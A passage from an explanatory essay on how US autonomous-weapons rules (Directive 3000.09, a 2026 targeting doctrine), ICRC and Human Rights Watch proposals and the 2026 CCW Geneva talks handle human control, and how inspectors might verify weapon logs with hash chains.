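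A newer Pentagon instruction also focuses on development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, software teams have had to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. An investigator could use these records to trace a programming fault, but they don't cover what a weapon did on a mission.

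### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot, since the directive also sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them. A commander may exercise that judgment hours before a shot, when deciding where the weapon will operate and what it may attack. The glossary does not define "appropriate", though it does define "operator" and "failure".

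A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. For example, if the perimeter robot's commander intended it to fire only within 100 metres of the fence, and the figure retreated beyond that line, the robot would have to stop or get further input. The operator would then be back in the loop, but only if the robot had measured the distance correctly.

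Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. It also exempts supervised weapons that attack objects in order to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. In 2023 the Department added supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Applied to different versions of the perimeter robot, the two editions give these results:

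| Version of the robot | Senior review in 2012? | Senior review in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at people the operator has approved as targets | No | No |
| Usually waits for approval, but has a mode in which it fires at people unless stopped | Yes | Yes |
| Fires at drones attacking the base unless stopped | No | No |
| Patrols away from the base and fires at drones attacking it unless stopped | Yes | No |

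For the last version, the 2023 exemption does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. All four versions would still need testing, a legal review and an understandable display. Limiting an exemption to weapons that target objects doesn't keep people out of danger, since the Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003 both had people aboard.

The 2012 edition also required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves if communications failed. The policy section of the 2023 edition does not include this rule, but the edition's definitions may partly replace it. A robot designed to choose its own targets when communications fail has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

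The definition of a supervised weapon is even stricter, if read literally. Operators must be able to end an engagement even when the weapon system fails, and the glossary lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure. If jamming blocks the operator's stop command to the perimeter robot, the robot seems to meet the definition only if it holds its fire whenever it loses contact. A manufacturer would probably argue for a looser reading.

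The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In the 2012 edition, the waiver could not cover the legal review that was part of the senior review. The 2023 waiver clause drops this exception, but another paragraph still requires the services to review the legality of the weapons they buy.

### What changed in 2026?

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and described it in a June report, which NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

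The doctrine's wording leaves the operator's future position unclear. She will be on the loop if "monitoring" includes the power to stop an action, but out of it if she can only watch. The wording also doesn't specify what the machine would initiate. It could be just a request for permission to fire, which would keep the operator in the loop. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but according to Bloomberg it does not provide them.

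A Pentagon official replied that the Department, which now calls itself the War Department, always keeps a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This need not contradict the doctrine, since the chapter describes a possible future rather than current practice. The reply is harder to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the Department does not count Patriot's software as AI or an interception as a critical decision.

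Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June, in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, that the president had told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. This was probably the memorandum that, according to Bloomberg, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. That deadline passed around the beginning of September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new directive, so the 2023 edition still seems to apply.

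The Pentagon has been speeding up approvals for weapons against drones, many of which could avoid senior review if an operator supervises them. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the announcement. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who refuses a request must document the reasons. The memorandum doesn't change the rules for using these weapons. But ten days gives a lawyer little time to find out how operators performed in tests with a fogged lens, and if nobody has run those tests, the lawyer will be under some pressure not to ask for them.

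The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, may affect supervision mainly through training. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations. The deadlines Vincent lists include one for directing the services on career fields in robotics, but none for rules on who must be able to stop a weapon. Career fields in robotics could give armed forces better operators than the hastily trained crews Hawley complained about.

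### What the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want

Critics of these weapons want firmer international limits. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to government experts meeting in Geneva, Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep draft rules under which only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and someone could always deactivate or neutralise it. She also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

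The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed wording for such a ban in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The wording would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. The version of the perimeter robot that fires at people unless somebody stops it would be illegal, no matter how good its display or how complete its log. The version that waits for approval would probably remain legal, because the draft rules concern weapons that engage targets without human intervention.

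The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions the wounded and the surrendering as well as civilians. A man who drops his rifle at the fence may move in a way that was not in the classifier's training data, and the operator on the loop has a few seconds to recognise that he is surrendering. The argument against banning such weapons is that a base attacked by many armed people at once may not have enough operators to approve every shot. But an armed force that relied on this argument would need to explain how the same few operators could supervise the shots properly.

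The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons that attack objects to target only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects can gain or lose their status as military objectives as their use changes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that has carried soldiers and then gone back to carrying civilians. A tank does not change its purpose in this way, so an operator who supervises an attack on tanks does not have to check for such a change.

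### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is an expert group's draft of possible rules, as it stood that December. Under this draft, states "should" provide understandable interfaces and train people in what the weapons can and cannot do. They "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict. The December text had no clause on traceability or on recording a weapon's behaviour.

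Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that some participants in the talks objected to the loss of earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July 2026 a requirement of this kind was back in the draft, according to the ICRC's paper. Australia then pointed out that these terms have separate technical meanings, according to a United Nations transcript. An engineer may call a classifier predictable because it always gives the same answer for the same picture. A classifier that always identifies a shepherd's staff as a rifle is predictable in that sense, but an operator who expected it to recognise a staff would be unlikely to call it predictable.

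The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later recounted in a United Nations transcript. Shortly before the adoption, according to a separate, automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to human judgment and control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the report should not oblige states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

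The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

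A CCW treaty is unlikely to require armed forces to display or record anything before late 2028, and the instrument that emerges then may be voluntary. In the meantime, the existing law of armed conflict still applies to autonomous weapons.

### What could an outsider check?

The public can read Directive 3000.09 but not the current targeting doctrine. Bloomberg reports that the latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018. Senior Pentagon officials review autonomous weapons, advised by a working group that includes only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. The directive does not require the officials to publish their conclusions. Members of Congress can ask for the review papers but may not be free to discuss what they learn.

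An outsider who had the papers would still need a standard to judge them by. "Readily understandable" could mean that operators liked the screen, or that they stopped 59 of 60 wrong shots in a test. Each weapon could have its own required figure, since armed forces can reasonably object that a missile defence crew cannot work to the same standard as someone guarding a fence. The directive already tells officials to develop concrete, testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI, and for applying the AI principles. Such figures may therefore exist, but the public can't see whether they are demanding.

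Much of the directive also depends on what the Department intends, which an inspector can't examine. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on which targets it is "intended" to engage, and the exemptions from senior review depend on how the Department intends to use it. By contrast, the chair of the Geneva group said, in the United Nations transcript that contains Turkey's statement, that a weapon fits the group's description because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. An inspector who found an unused automatic mode in the perimeter robot's software could therefore tell whether the robot fit the Geneva description, but to apply the American directive she would still have to ask what the mode was for.

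Inspectors could run the do-nothing test by sending a dummy towards the fence while nobody is at the console. But the owner could change the robot's mode after they left, possibly by editing one line in a file. Counting missile launchers is a more reliable check because a launcher is difficult to build overnight.

After a strike, outsiders can often establish who died, but not how the decision was made. Bloomberg mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. Nothing in its report indicates that software chose the target. Relatives and journalists can count the dead and collect fragments of the weapon, but they can't tell from these whether anyone approved the shot, or what was on that person's screen.

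Investigators would need the log to check compliance, but armed forces have good reasons to keep it secret. Neither the 2023 directive nor the December 2025 draft prescribes a log's contents or format, so investigators might have to learn a new format for every weapon. The draft provides only for internal investigations. It encourages states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Even the convention's own procedures for checking on its parties are fragile. According to Anews, procedural disagreements prevented the November conference from reviewing how states were implementing the existing treaty.

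### Could inspectors check a secret log?

An armed force could use cryptographic hashes to let inspectors verify a log without publishing it. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character in the file changes the number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The perimeter robot could calculate a hash of its recording every minute and send it to a court or an international body, which could not tell from the hash what the cameras saw. At 32 bytes each, the 720 hashes from a twelve-hour night would take up 23 kilobytes, whereas the video would take up about 173 gigabytes.

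If the robot shot the shepherd, the armed force could show inspectors the recording in a guarded room. The inspectors would recalculate the hashes and compare them with those sent on the night of the shooting. Because someone else already holds those hashes, the armed force could not alter the recording unnoticed. A digital signature alone would not reveal a change, because the armed force holds the key and could sign an altered recording. If each minute's hash also covers the previous minute's hash, the inspectors could detect a missing minute too.

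This would prove only that nobody had changed the recording after the robot sent the hash. A recorder would pass the check even if it never stored the operator's screen or somebody had supplied it with false pictures from the start. The check could not be applied to a robot that sent no hashes.

Armed forces would object to the inspection itself. An inspector who watches the thermal video learns the distance at which the camera can distinguish a man from a deer. Showing only the minutes around the shot would reveal less, but then nobody could check how the robot behaved on ordinary nights. To find out why the classifier detected a rifle, inspectors would also have to test it with altered images, for instance with the fence post covered. The owner's technicians could run these tests on a sealed computer, so that no source code or training data left the room, as Turkey insists. But the results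 would still show what causes the classifier to make mistakes, which would be useful to an enemy. An armed force is therefore more likely to accept a judge or auditor from its own country, with a security clearance, than a foreign inspector.

The armed force could publish some test results at much lower risk. If trained operators stopped 54 of 60 wrong shots, publishing that figure would show the public that operators had failed to stop one in ten, and would give an enemy little help in attacking the base. But unless outsiders had watched the tests, the public would have to trust the armed force's own count.
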